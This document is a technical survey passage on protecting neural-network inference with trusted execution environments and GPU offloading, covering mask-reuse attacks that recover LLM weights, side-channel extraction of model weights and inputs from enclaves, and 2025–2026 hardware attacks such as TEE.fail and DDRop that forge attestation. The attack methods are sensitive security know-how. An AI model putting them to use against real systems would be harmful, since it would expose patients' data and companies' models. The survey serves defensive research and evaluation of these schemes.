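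Orca and VeilTune need a trusted party to act as the dealer, and a TEE can take on that role. Otak, by Nawaz and colleagues, does this in an inference system for two cloud providers that do not collude, such as Microsoft Azure and Amazon AWS. It uses TEEs only in the offline phase, to produce the function-secret-sharing keys for ReLU and max pooling. The providers' ordinary machines do everything else with cryptography, including the linear layers.

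The TEE never handles the images or the weights, and its code is under 1,300 lines. Nawaz and colleagues compare this with earlier systems that put far more inside one TEE, and whose TEE code was 15 to 29 times as long. In dollars, Otak's processor and network costs were 5.4 to 385 times lower than those of earlier two-server cryptographic systems. Most of the saving comes from lower network costs. Otak uses more processor time per ReLU than garbled circuits do (1.3 milliseconds against 0.45), but traffic between providers costs more than processor time.

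With only one TEE at each provider, an attacker who extracted its masks could unmask the ReLU inputs that the servers see, as in Slalom. Otak therefore gives each provider three TEEs, each from a different vendor. Each TEE draws a random number, and the mask is the sum of all three. For example, modulo 101, a mask of 77 might be 20 + 30 + 27, and an attacker who learned only the 20 would know nothing about the 77. The TEEs also generate the keys jointly through a small MPC protocol, so none of them ever holds the mask.

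Otak stays private if an attacker breaks one vendor's TEEs at both providers and also controls one provider's ordinary machines, but not if two vendors' chips are broken or the providers collude. It also relies on homomorphic secret sharing, a technique related to homomorphic encryption, to prepare the random numbers for the linear layers. Otak therefore uses all three kinds of trust from the table, but unlike Goten, it can withstand a break of one vendor's chips. Nawaz and colleagues tested only inference and assume that both providers follow the protocol.

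*Silentflow* (2025) reduces the TEE's part further. The TEE expands only a handful of random seeds, which still have to stay secret, and untrusted hardware does the rest of the work of producing the random numbers that MPC uses up in comparisons. For a seed tree 20 levels deep, the TEE performs 20 expansions and the untrusted hardware about 2.1 million.

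## Attacks on schemes that reuse their masks

Cryptographic protocols are still too slow for interactive language models. Running the whole model in a TEE also slows it by a factor of about 50, according to *TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024). Researchers have therefore returned to masked offloading, but mostly for the new purpose of protecting a model's weights on the user's own machine.

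Suppose a company sells the hospital a medical language model that runs on the hospital's own machines, so that patients' notes never leave the building. This reverses the roles in the earlier example, because the hospital now owns the GPU and supplies the input, while the company worries that the hospital, or someone who has broken into its network, will copy the weights. Besides privacy, *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives two other reasons for running models locally: robots and cars cannot wait for a remote server, and phones now have chips fast enough to run them.

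### Hiding weights by shuffling them

The simplest defence keeps a few layers in the TEE and leaves the rest readable on the GPU. Li and colleagues tested such designs against an attacker who copies the readable layers and retrains the missing ones with 1% of the training data. On average, the stolen copies were 1.7 to 1.8 times as accurate as models the same attacker could build without seeing any weights, compared with 2.5 times when no layers were protected.

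Their own system, TransLinkGuard, sends every layer to the GPU but shuffles its weights first. In the earlier example, the weights (3, 5) and the input (4, 7) gave 47. The company could ship the weights as (5, 3), and the TEE, which knows the order, would supply the input as (7, 4). The GPU would then get 5 × 7 + 3 × 4 = 47. Someone who copied the weights without knowing the order would compute 5 × 4 + 3 × 7 = 41. A layer with 4,096 positions has far too many possible orders to try.

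Each layer has its own order, so the TEE must rearrange the data between layers. If the GPU's owner could see the same numbers before and after this step, they could work out the new order. The TEE therefore adds a random mask before it rearranges the numbers. The GPU multiplies the masked numbers by the next layer's weights, and the TEE subtracts the product of the mask and those weights, as in Slalom.

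Against the same attacker, TransLinkGuard brought the factor down to 1.01, and the model's accuracy barely changed. The TEE performed less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, compared with 3 to 38% in the other designs. However, Li and colleagues counted operations and did not time the system, and their count leaves out the mask products, which they assign to an offline phase.

### The cost of a fresh mask

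Computing those products is the slow part. In LLaMA-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the TEE has to multiply each mask by a 224 MB table of weights. According to Saini and colleagues, this takes more than 70 milliseconds per layer, or over 2 seconds per token.

They also measured a delay of 187 seconds before the first token of an answer to a 128-token prompt, using fresh masks, an SGX enclave and an Nvidia A100 GPU. The enclave ran on a single thread, so this figure is pessimistic, but even a perfect speed-up across the test machine's 16 cores would leave a delay of about 12 seconds.

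Li and colleagues suggest preparing the products in advance, but storing them then becomes the problem. Each product has 4,096 four-byte entries per layer, so 32 layers take about 0.5 MB per token, and a million tokens would take more than 500 GB.

The shortcut is to prepare a small set of masks and their products once, then combine the masks at random whenever the TEE needs a new one. Combining the stored products in the same way gives the new mask's product. Ten stored masks take up 0.7 MB per layer, and combining them takes 0.23 milliseconds. With this method, the first token arrived after 3.6 seconds, and the protected model still produced only 18 tokens per second, compared with 240 for an unprotected GPU.

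### Why the combinations are not random enough

Suppose the TEE in the earlier example stores a single mask, (77, 50), and its product with the weights, 77. For each input it draws a random multiplier. If the multiplier is 2, the mask becomes (53, 100) modulo 101 and its product becomes 53. The GPU receives (57, 6) and returns 3 × 57 + 5 × 6 = 201, which is 100 modulo 101. The TEE subtracts 53 to get the correct answer, 47.

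A truly random mask for two inputs can take 101 × 101 = 10,201 values, but the multiples of the stored mask (77, 50) take only 101. An attacker who worked out that mask could narrow the input from 10,201 possibilities to 101. The multiples of one mask form a line, combinations of two masks fill at most a plane, and combinations of ten fill at most ten dimensions, however randomly the TEE chooses the multipliers. The masked layer in LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 inputs, so its masks should fill 14,336 dimensions.

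The GPU's owner does not know the stored masks at first. But every message contains a combination of the same ten masks, so the owner can use the messages together to work out which ten dimensions the masks occupy, and the masks hide nothing outside those dimensions.

### What the attacks recovered

Saini and colleagues simulated a system like TransLinkGuard that uses stored masks, and recovered its secret permutations and weights. The reconstructed LLaMA-3 8B answered 82.34% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, the same share as the original. It ran at the full 240 tokens per second because it no longer needed the TEE. The table gives the time to recover one layer's secrets on a single thread with ten stored masks.

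| Model | Weights that each mask multiplies | Time for one layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 224 MB | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 441 MB | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 896 MB | 25.4 minutes |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 3.25 GB | 100.7 minutes |

At this rate, attacking all 32 layers of the smallest model would take a little over three hours. Storing more masks only lengthened the attack in proportion to their number, and memory limits how many the TEE can store. For LLaMA-3 8B, a TEE with 128 MB can store at most 56 masks per layer. Combining a random subset of the masks each time did not prevent the attack either.

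The attack applies to TransLinkGuard only if whoever deploys it reuses masks. Li and colleagues specify that the TEE uses each mask once, which would defeat the attack. Saini and colleagues argue that the overhead of fresh masks would force designers to reuse them. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about deployments, not a finding about the published design. The attacker must also be able to choose the inputs to the TEE. A TEE could check for unusual inputs. Saini and colleagues did not test such defences, though they argue that these would not repair the underlying flaw.

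Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, store a small set of secrets by design, but use them to check the GPU's work. The TEE hides test inputs, whose correct answers it knows, among the real data. It makes each test by randomly combining ten stored ones, so the tests span at most ten dimensions, fewer than the real data. In a simulation of Soter, Saini and colleagues could reliably distinguish the tests from the real data. A dishonest GPU could then compute the tests correctly and falsify everything else. They did not simulate TSQP separately, but it uses the same mechanism. The attack defeats the integrity check but does not recover any weights.

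Saini and colleagues use no side channel. They assume a TEE that leaks nothing and use only the messages that the GPU is supposed to receive, so a better processor would not fix the flaw. They suggest that a trusted server could send the device single-use mask products instead. For LLaMA-3 8B at 18 tokens per second, this would take about 75 megabits per second, and the device could no longer work offline. The server would also have to compute the products. Li and colleagues put the masked layers at about a third of a model's parameters, so the company would do about a third of the arithmetic itself.

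### Slalom, Goten and DarKnight

The attacks do not break Slalom, Goten or DarKnight, which draw new masks each time, but they show what would happen if someone deployed these systems with reused masks.

Reusing masks in Slalom would put the input at risk, because the GPU already has the weights. A provider that ran out of stored masks and their products with the weights might combine old ones. The first layer of VGG16 takes 150,528 values per image, and combinations of ten masks would cover only ten of those dimensions, so the GPU's operator could learn nearly everything about the image.

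The TEE reuses Slalom's check vector s, but s stays safe because it never reaches the GPU. Soter's tests have to pass through the GPU, so the GPU's owner can collect them.

Goten is closer to TransLinkGuard, since it also hides the weights. It uses new masks u and v for every product. If the enclaves used the same u before and after a weight update, the GPUs would receive W − u and then the new weights minus u, and the difference would be the update.

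DarKnight puts the same noise into several mixtures, so its privacy depends on a limit on how many GPUs collude. But the TEE draws new noise and coefficients for each batch, so an attacker cannot accumulate information about the masks across batches.

It is less clear whether the Slalom variant proposed by Bruhns and colleagues is vulnerable. Its masks are sums of a secret subset of several hundred public vectors. In a layer with thousands of inputs, such sums also lie in a small part of the space, which the GPU's operator knows. The difficulty of the subset sum problem hides which vectors the TEE chose, but this may not be enough to hide the input. This is a deduction from how the scheme builds its masks, not a demonstrated attack. Saini and colleagues cite the scheme but do not examine it. They list Tempo, the training system by Xu and Fang, among the systems that reuse stored secrets,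 but they do not attack it either.

### Weights that resemble a public model

Even with fresh masks, TransLinkGuard may not protect the weights. Companies often build a proprietary model by fine-tuning a public one, which changes the weights only slightly. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can use the public model to undo most of the protection.

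Seven published schemes can be reduced to four operations on a table of weights: shuffling the columns, multiplying each column by a secret factor, changing a few entries, and adding a low-rank table, whose columns are all combinations of the same few columns. The TEE can undo each of these with little computation. Adding a completely random table would hide the weights much better, but the TEE would need as much arithmetic to remove its effect as to compute the layer itself.

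The operations take little compute because they change so little. Shuffling moves a column and scaling lengthens or shortens it, but neither changes its direction, meaning the proportions between its entries. Changing a few entries barely changes that direction. A low-rank table hides only a few dimensions of each column, the same weakness that stored masks have. An attacker can therefore match the disguised columns to those of the public model.

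Zhou and colleagues attacked five of the schemes, including TransLinkGuard and TSQP, and a combination of all four operations. They used four models with 86 million to 1.54 billion parameters and assumed an attacker with at most 1% of the task's training data. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the stolen copies reached about 90% accuracy against each defence. Training the public model on the same data without using the protected weights gave 62.5%, and having the unprotected weights gave 91.1%.

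This attack works even when masks are not reused, but it needs a public model related to the protected one. It produces a copy that performs almost as well, whereas the reuse attack by Saini and colleagues recovers the exact weights without a public model. Training a model from scratch therefore reduces the risk from the comparison with public weights, and using truly fresh masks prevents the reuse attack.

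Changing the secret keys more often does not necessarily help. Each change gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights, and comparing versions can make the weights easier to recover. One-time masks do not have this problem.

Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise, in which the TEE mixes several columns together and several rows together. This reduced the accuracy of the stolen copies to 62.2%, about what the attacker could achieve without the weights. Results varied by task. In the worst case, film-review classification with a small Qwen model, the copy was still 1.31 times as accurate as one built without the weights.

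The new disguise took 903 milliseconds for one block of the language model BERT, about as long as the best earlier one, which took 923. This is slow, since all 12 blocks would take almost 11 seconds, mostly for data transfers and the TEE's work, but the prototype used ordinary Python code that leaves much room for improvement. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues tested the disguise only against their existing attack, without adapting the attack to it, and they do not claim that the disguise is secure in general.

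### New mixing for every batch

*Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (Belikov and Fedotov, 2026) describes a scheme that protects the prompt but not the weights. It is meant for providers that run openly available models on a few confidential GPUs, which have their own TEE, and many ordinary ones. The confidential GPU does most of the work and sends some of the multiplications in the attention layers to the ordinary GPUs.

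One scheme avoids the compute-heavy mask product by mixing the tokens of a batch with each other. For example, if two tokens have the values 4 and 7 and the weight is 3, the trusted side could send 4 + 2 × 7 = 18 and 4 + 7 = 11 to the ordinary GPU, which returns 54 and 33. The trusted side subtracts 33 from 54 to get the second token's result, 21, then subtracts 21 from 33 to get the first's, 12. It draws a new mixing table for every batch and never has to multiply anything by the weights.

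The method resembles DarkKnight's mixing, but it works on decimals and lacks the security of a one-time pad. With the fastest kind of mixing table, the ordinary GPU can compute exactly how the tokens' features vary together. Belikov and Fedotov therefore add about 5% random rows, called shield vectors, that are up to ten times as large as the real ones. With the largest shields, standard statistical methods for separating mixed signals mostly failed. Knowing 100 of the tokens in a batch did not help an attacker recover the rest.

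Belikov and Fedotov did better with a neural network trained to recognise which texts had gone into a batch. It scored 82% with weak shielding and 23 to 50% with several of the stronger settings, compared with about 6% for guessing. In a harder test, recovering individual tokens, the network did little better than guessing when the batch mixed many short texts. But it scored 41% on a batch of four texts of 64 tokens each, even with shields five times the usual size. A hospital that processes a few long patient records at a time would be closer to the four-text case.

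Belikov and Fedotov report an overhead of 20 to 30% for most batch sizes, compared with sending the data to the other GPU unprotected. But for a batch of 512 tokens, the trusted GPU would have finished sooner by doing the multiplication itself, because creating the mixing table, mixing and unmixing took 2.8 milliseconds and the outsourced multiplication took only 0.44. Several multiplications can share one mixing table, but GELO would still need to create the table much faster. In a prototype with four GPUs, throughput fell from 3,679 to 669 tokens per second, mostly because of slow data transfers.

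They argue that the scheme is secure because many different inputs could have produced the same mixed data, but they state that this is not a cryptographic proof.

### Splitting up convolutions

*MirageNet* (Zheng, Li and Ding, 2026) hides weights, but only in convolutional networks such as VGG16. It writes each filter (a small table of weights that slides over the image) as a secret combination of a few shared filters plus a remainder, then adds decoy filters and shuffles everything. The GPU runs all the filters, and the TEE uses the secret coefficients to combine the results, so the TEE never computes a convolution. Accuracy did not change in any of the 12 reported tests.

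The stolen copies were on average 0.56 times as accurate as those of an attacker who ignored the protected weights. For GroupCover, an earlier scheme that mixes groups of filters, the factor was 1.14. A factor below 1 means that the disguised weights were a bad starting point for this attack. It does not mean better protection than a factor of 1, because a sensible attacker would ignore the disguised weights and start from the public model. Throughput was 71% of the paper's TEE-and-GPU baseline, compared with 56% for GroupCover.

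The preprint appears unfinished. Its abstract gives a figure of 16% less overhead than comparable schemes, next to a note to replace it with the actual value. The description of the masks is also inconsistent. In the preparation phase, the TEE draws one mask for the whole network and stores the mask's products with the weights. During inference, it draws new noise for every input but subtracts the stored products, which gives the right answer only if the noise is the same as the original mask. The TEE must therefore either compute a new product for each input, which the method is meant to avoid, or use the same mask for every input, which would expose the differences between inputs.

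## What neural networks leak from inside a trusted execution environment

Saini and colleagues recovered a model's weights while assuming that the TEE itself leaks nothing. Slalom, Goten and DarKnight rely on the same assumption. Using fresh masks prevents the attack on reused masks, but it does not protect against someone who can observe the TEE, because the TEE holds both the masks and the unmasked data.

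In masked offloading, the TEE keeps the masks, or the seeds and coefficients used to generate them, and performs every operation that cannot be done on masked values. It therefore handles each layer's unmasked values, called activations.

Some of these secrets are far smaller than the data they protect. Anyone who learned Slalom's seed could unmask every layer of every image that used it. When DarKnight mixes four images with one noise array, 25 coefficients protect about 600,000 pixel values. Those coefficients are the main obstacle to recovering the images for a provider that controls all the GPUs.

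### What the designers assumed

The designers of these systems knew about side channels, but none of them tested whether their own system leaks through one.

| Work | Secrets in the TEE | Position on side channels |
|---|---|---|
| Slalom, Tramèr and Boneh | Mask seed, check vector, activations | A footnote acknowledges attacks on SGX and expects Intel's updates to make it secure enough in time |
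| Goten, Ng and colleagues | Training data, weights, seeds, activations | A compiler setting meant to avoid data-dependent branches |
| DarKnight, Hashemi and colleagues | Noise, mixing coefficients, activations | Out of scope, because fixes for many attacks were under way |
| MirageNet, Zheng and colleagues | Secret coefficients, filter order, mask products | Assumes a perfectly secure TEE |
| The study of disguised weights by Zhou and colleagues | Keys that undo the disguise, normalisation, softmax | Out of scope |

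Tramèr and Boneh add that if Intel's fixes fell short, another TEE could replace SGX, such as Sanctum (a research design for RISC-V processors) or a separate security chip. Zheng and colleagues mention masking some intermediate results against side channels and removing the masks with operations that always take the same time. But their experiments assume a perfect TEE, so they don't show that this works.

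Goten's compiler setting is a weak safeguard. Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, point out that a compiler can add branches to branch-free source code or remove branches that the source contains. Developers must therefore inspect the machine code to know whether their program branches. Goten's setting also adapts the code to the processor that compiles it, so the machine code may differ between machines.

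The attackers assumed in these papers have most of the access that a side-channel attack needs. Zheng and colleagues, for example, assume the attacker can observe everything outside the TEE. On a rented server, the party that can read the GPU's memory usually also controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and most of the attacks below need only that control.

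### Access patterns, branches and repeated ciphertexts

A TEE encrypts the contents of its memory, but ordinary software still manages that memory. The operating system supplies an SGX enclave with memory in 4 KB pages and steps in whenever the enclave needs a page that is not available, so it can learn which pages the enclave uses and in what order. Spielman and colleagues cite earlier work that extracted text, images and complete cryptographic keys from such access patterns.

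A branch is a point where a program takes one of two paths depending on a value. Many libraries implement ReLU as a branch that writes a zero if the number is negative and otherwise does nothing. For an input of −3 the program writes to memory, and for an input of 4 it does not. Anyone who can see the writes can tell which numbers are negative without reading the numbers themselves.

Timing can also reveal which branch a program took, because one path may take longer than the other. Even a single instruction can vary in running time. Some x86 processors take a different amount of time to process extremely small floating-point numbers, and according to Spielman and colleagues, Gongye, Fei and Wahl used this to recover complete models in certain cases. That attack needs the exact running time of each layer, and it is unclear whether it works on the libraries people use in practice.

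Ciphertext side channels come from the way TEEs encrypt large memories. To allow fast access to any address, AMD's SEV, Intel's TDX and the newer SGX encrypt each small block separately, and the ciphertext depends only on the content and the address. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times. A counter that made every write look different would use extra memory and time.

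Suppose the TEE computes ReLU for two numbers in turn and writes both results to the same address. For −3 and −8, both results are 0, so the ciphertext stays the same, whereas for 4 and 7 it changes. An observer learns only whether the results were equal. But two arbitrary decimals are almost never equal, so a match probably means that both inputs were negative.

### The predicted class

The first of these experiments is in *Privado* (Grover, Tople and colleagues, 2018), published the same year as Tramèr and Boneh's Slalom. As in the hospital example, a company hosts a network that finds diseases in radiological images, and hospitals send it encrypted scans. *Privado* examines whether the cloud provider could learn the network's output from the enclave's memory accesses.

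A simulated attack targeted two small networks running in Torch, one that recognised handwritten digits from MNIST with 99% accuracy and one that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 79% accuracy. The attacker ran its own labelled images through each network, recorded the memory accesses at the ReLU layers, and trained a simple classifier on these records. The classifier then identified the class of other users' encrypted images from the memory accesses alone.

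The attacker predicted the correct class for 97% of the digits and 71% of the photographs, where guessing would give 10%. The attacker was almost as accurate as the network, despite being unable to read the images. Grover and colleagues did not reconstruct any image, but if a network makes medical diagnoses, the predicted class reveals the diagnosis.

The fix works because every such branch in a network either assigns a value or does nothing. A tool finds these branches and replaces each with a processor instruction that does the same work in both cases. The modified Torch added 17.18% overhead on average across 11 networks, including ones trained on ImageNet. The tool also removes code that the network does not need, which cuts the trusted code by 34.7%, but it does not address timing.

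This fix may not be enough against ciphertext side channels either. The new instruction always writes a result. If the program stores the result over the input, a positive number replaces itself and the ciphertext stays the same, while a negative number becomes zero and the ciphertext changes, so an attacker who can see the ciphertext can again learn the sign. This follows from how the two mechanisms work. Grover and colleagues could not have tested it, because researchers first described ciphertext side channels in 2021, after their work.

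### Weights

Spielman and colleagues targeted the weights instead, using a network with 11 inputs that ran in an SGX enclave on TensorFlow Microlite, a library for small devices. Their attack exploited the exponential function, which sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions use. Standard math libraries handle very large and very small inputs to this function through separate code paths. The values at which the path changes are public, so an attacker who finds a network input that produces one of them learns an exact constraint on the weights between that input and the function.

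The attacker had administrator rights and could choose the network's inputs, but needed no physical access. A public tool let the attacker pause the enclave after every instruction, so the record of its memory accesses contained no noise. Spielman and colleagues recovered all of the first layer's weights and biases. About 20 runs of the network per weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places. Attacks that see only a model's outputs need about 100 queries per parameter.

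An 11-input network is a toy example, and the attack recovered weights from deeper layers only partially and under specific conditions. But the underlying problem is more general. Spielman and colleagues surveyed common machine-learning libraries and found input-dependent memory accesses in activation functions throughout them.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) attacks larger networks through ciphertext side channels, mainly targeting AMD's SEV. Matches between ciphertexts reveal too little to recover millions of weights exactly, and a few wrong weights can ruin a network. The attack therefore trains a second network to generate different weights that perform the same task, using the record of matches from one run.

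The attacker in this experiment controls the host machine but never queries the target and does not know its structure. It needs data of the same type, such as chest X-rays, but does not need examples of the conditions that the target distinguishes. The table compares the accuracy of the targets and the copies.

| Task | Target network | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | LeNet | 90–95% | 83–88% |
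| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 86–89% |
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | ResNet | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | ResNet, one small copy | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | ResNet, one deeper copy | 90–95% | 76–83% |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | ResNet, 21 small copies voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

Yuan and colleagues summarise the results as 77 to 97% accuracy, a range that excludes the single small copy on ImageNet. Guessing would score 50% on the two-class tasks, so the chest X-ray copies did well above chance, though they were clearly worse than the originals. The ten-class result is stronger, because a vote among copies made from one set of recordings nearly matched the target.

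An attacker who started from a copy and could query the target matched its accuracy using labels for about 15% as many images as the target's training set contained, compared with at least 80% when starting from scratch. For chest X-rays, an attacker with a copy could correctly tell whether an image had been in the training data about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing and about 72% with the real weights.

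The most precise recording tool did not run on the latest AMD firmware, so for the smaller networks Yuan and colleagues simulated its records in software. They report that the simulated and real records were identical for the programs where they could compare the two, and that the attack still worked when the record missed 63 of every 64 writes.

### Inputs

The scans matter more to the hospital than the weights do. *CipherSteal* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of ciphertext records to reconstruct the inputs of 13 networks, both during classification of images and videos and during training. The tests covered five datasets and more than 100 combinations of network, software and attacker knowledge, and the success rate was above 90% in half of those combinations.

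The method first turns the record into a blurred image, then adds the missing detail with a generative model trained on the attacker's own data. Part of each reconstructed image is therefore a plausible guess, so a reconstructed scan could show the right disease but the wrong anatomical details. One measure of success is whether the target network gives the same prediction for the reconstructed image as for the original, and a reconstruction can do well on it without being an exact copy.

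Even approximate training images are useful to an attacker. Yuan and colleagues trained a new network on the images they had reconstructed, and its predictions agreed with the target's more than 98% of the time. Using this network to construct images meant to fool the target raised the success rate of such attacks from 0 to 30%.

The attacker in this case must first run some images through the target to learn how its records relate to its inputs. These images need not come from the same classes. For a network trained on ImageNet, this preparation took about five hours on one older GPU, and reconstructing 100 inputs then took less than a second. As in the earlier paper, some of the records came from an emulated tool.

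*Relocate-Vote* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a ciphertext side channel to obtain information about the tokens a language model is processing. The method depends on sparsity, meaning that many of the stored values are zero. *TDXRay* (2026) describes attacks on language models that process user prompts inside Intel TDX. These attacks use traces that a program leaves in hardware it shares with other software, and they do not read encrypted memory. Intel excludes this kind of leak from TDX's threat model.

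### What carries over to masked offloading

None of these experiments attacked a masked offloading system. The targets ran entirely inside a TEE, except for the large vision transformers in HyperTheft, where the TEE protected only the attention layers and the other weights were public. The evidence against Slalom, Goten and DarKnight therefore comes from attacks on the same kinds of hardware and the same operations.

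Matrix multiplication performs the same steps whatever the input, but Grover and colleagues and Spielman and colleagues show that ReLU and the exponential function may not, depending on the library. So the claim in both papers by Yuan and colleagues, that networks are safe from ordinary side channels because their steps don't depend on the input, does not always hold. Masked offloading sends the matrix multiplications to the GPU and keeps the activation functions in the TEE, so the operations that can leak overlap heavily with those that stay in the TEE.

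The non-linear layers are also the main cause of ciphertext matches. Yuan and colleagues inspected the records by hand and traced most of the leakage in HyperTheft to functions that map many inputs to few outputs, such as ReLU. Quantisation could make matches even more common, because two integers are more likely to be equal than two decimals. Slalom's TEE, for example, applies ReLU to integers.

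Masked offloading would remove other parts of the leakage. When a network runs fully inside the TEE, matrix multiplication repeatedly writes partial sums to the same addresses, and these writes add to the record. With masked offloading, the GPU computes those sums on masked values. Nobody has measured how much information the remaining record contains, so the accuracy figures above do not transfer directly.

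An attacker's gain also depends on the system. HyperTheft would add nothing against Slalom or DarKnight, whose GPUs already have the weights, but would matter for Goten, which hides them. In Slalom and DarKnight, knowing the weights makes leaks about the activations more useful. VGG16's first layer computes 3.2 million outputs from the 150,528 values of an image. If the TEE's ReLU revealed which outputs were negative, the provider would learn, for each output, the sign of a known weighted sum of up to 27 input values. That is about 21 signs per input value. This is a deduction from the network's structure, and it would not apply to an enclave whose ReLU has no branches and whose writes do not reveal matching values.

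The masks, seeds and coefficients used in masked offloading are also secret, but these attacks did not target them. The code that expands a seed is probably the best-protected part of the enclave, because developers have spent years hardening cryptographic libraries and far less time hardening machine-learning ones. However, hardening against timing attacks does not stop ciphertext side channels, which have exposed private keys in cryptographic software on AMD's SEV.

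### The case for leaving side channels out

The designers have good reasons for treating the TEE's security as a separate problem. Slalom's proof covers the messages between the TEE and the GPU, so it stays valid if a better TEE replaces SGX. Running the whole network inside the same TEE would expose the same activations, and the partial sums as well. However, masking adds another secret that can leak, because a network that never leaves the TEE needs no masks.

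The expectation that updates would fix the leaks has held up less well. Tramèr and Boneh's footnote refers to attacks from 2018 that Intel was addressing with updates, and Yuan and colleagues confirm in CipherSteal that AMD also promptly fixed most of the flaws in its TEE. But their own attack assumes a fully updated processor, because it exploits a design property of SEV-SNP that AMD could not easily change. SGX likewise leaves page management to the operating system by design, and Intel tells developers to prevent secret-dependent memory accesses themselves. The manufacturer may therefore not intend to supply the firmware update a hospital is waiting for.

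On newer hardware with Intel TDX, software outside the TEE gets zeros when it tries to read the TEE's encrypted memory, which blocks the easiest way to collect ciphertexts. An attacker with physical access can still read them from the connection between the processor and the memory.

The strongest argument for masked offloading is that it leaves less code in the TEE, a point Zheng and colleagues make and the experiments partly support. A program that only masks, unmasks, checks results and applies a few simple functions is small enough for developers to inspect instruction by instruction, and Privado's tool shows that they can remove the branches automatically. Yuan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, adding a little noise to intermediate results before the TEE writes them to memory, so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertexts. In Slalom, the noise would have to come after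 the correctness check, which needs exact numbers.

It is unknown how much such hardening would slow a masked system. Privado's 17% overhead is relative to a run in which the enclave also does the multiplications. With masking, Slalom processes an image with VGG16 in about a tenth of the time the enclave takes alone. If most of Privado's extra time goes into the non-linear layers, which Slalom's TEE still computes, the same number of extra seconds would add about ten times as large a percentage to Slalom's runtime and could cancel much of the speed-up.

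## Hardware attacks on trusted execution environments in 2025 and 2026

In Slalom, Tramèr and Boneh expected that SGX could likely be "made sufficiently secure". Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published four attacks that challenge this expectation more than the experiments on neural networks, which inferred secrets from the traces that particular programs left. The new attacks target the TEE itself, so they threaten any program inside it.

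All four attacks assume an attacker who already controls the server's hypervisor or operating system, as the hospital's provider does. TEE.fail and SKYFALL read secrets but leave the TEE's protections in place. DDRop and Mior corrupt those protections, so the attacker can also change what the TEE holds.

### Reading secrets: TEE.fail and SKYFALL

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published in October 2025, needs physical access. The attacker places a device costing under $1,000 on the connection between the processor and its DDR5 memory, the type in current servers, and records the encrypted data that pass. Like a ciphertext side channel, the attack relies on repeated ciphertexts. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes how the researchers built a dictionary that translates such ciphertexts back into readable values,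 which works for data that can take only a few different values.

With this method, the researchers extracted keys from Intel and AMD TEEs. They also ran unprotected GPU jobs that still passed Nvidia's attestation, which is meant to assure customers that a confidential GPU is doing the work. This matters for machine learning because people already use TEEs to train proprietary AI models, according to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*.

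Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had worked only on the third generation, which uses the older DDR4 memory.

SKYFALL needs no physical access. It exploits a flaw in AMD processors, CVE-2026-40671, that lets privileged software such as the hypervisor read data left over inside the processor. *SKYFALL* demonstrates this on the state of virtual machines that SEV-SNP protects, AMD's decrypted microcode (the processor's internal low-level program), and memory reserved for system firmware.

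The first attack is the important one for the hospital. When a confidential virtual machine fails to start, the processor leaves part of its saved state in a cache without the usual clean-up. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the team from ETH Zurich and Google recovered the contents of a virtual machine's registers, which hold the values a processor is working on, and a disk-encryption key from a test machine.

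To get the key, the team changed the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. A real provider could not do that to the hospital's machine without changing the hash in the attestation report, so the experiment skipped the difficult step of pausing an unmodified machine at the right moment. The researchers say that a hypervisor could use an existing tool to step through the virtual machine until the key appears. This is plausible, because Spielman and colleagues similarly paused an SGX enclave after every instruction.

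SKYFALL builds on Transient Scheduler Attacks, a group of AMD flaws that became public in July 2025. It exploits gaps left by AMD's updates for those flaws.

### Corrupting the protection: DDRop and Mior

DDRop (September 2026) prevents writes from reaching memory. If the TEE stores 77 at an address that held 20 and the write never arrives, the TEE later reads the old ciphertext, decrypts it correctly to 20 and continues with that value. The encryption guarantees that outsiders cannot read the value, but not that the value is the latest one written, a property called freshness.

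The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) explains that current server TEEs omit freshness checks, which detect stale data, to cover a cloud server's large memory. The older SGX chips that Tramèr and Boneh, and Hashemi and colleagues, tested on did have these checks, using a tree of checksums. Intel later dropped the tree to support more memory, so in this respect SGX became less secure after Slalom.

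*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. Once it is installed, the attack runs entirely in software and needs no further physical access. Earlier DDR5 devices such as TEE.fail's were bulky and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

On Intel TDX, the researchers switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host copy its memory in readable form. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. They then restored the original data, and the victim kept running with an unchanged attestation status. The attack works only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. An optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds stronger checks that stop one virtual machine from tampering with another's data.

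The stronger mode does not prevent DDRop's other main attack. The attacker starts a virtual machine, loads any software into it, and overwrites the record of that software with the record of a legitimate program. TDX then signs a valid attestation report for the legitimate program, even though the virtual machine is running the attacker's software. A hospital that requires the stronger mode could therefore still send its scans to the attacker.

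De Meulemeester and colleagues also list the newer SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP as affected on DDR5 servers, but describe the debug-mode and forgery results only for TDX.

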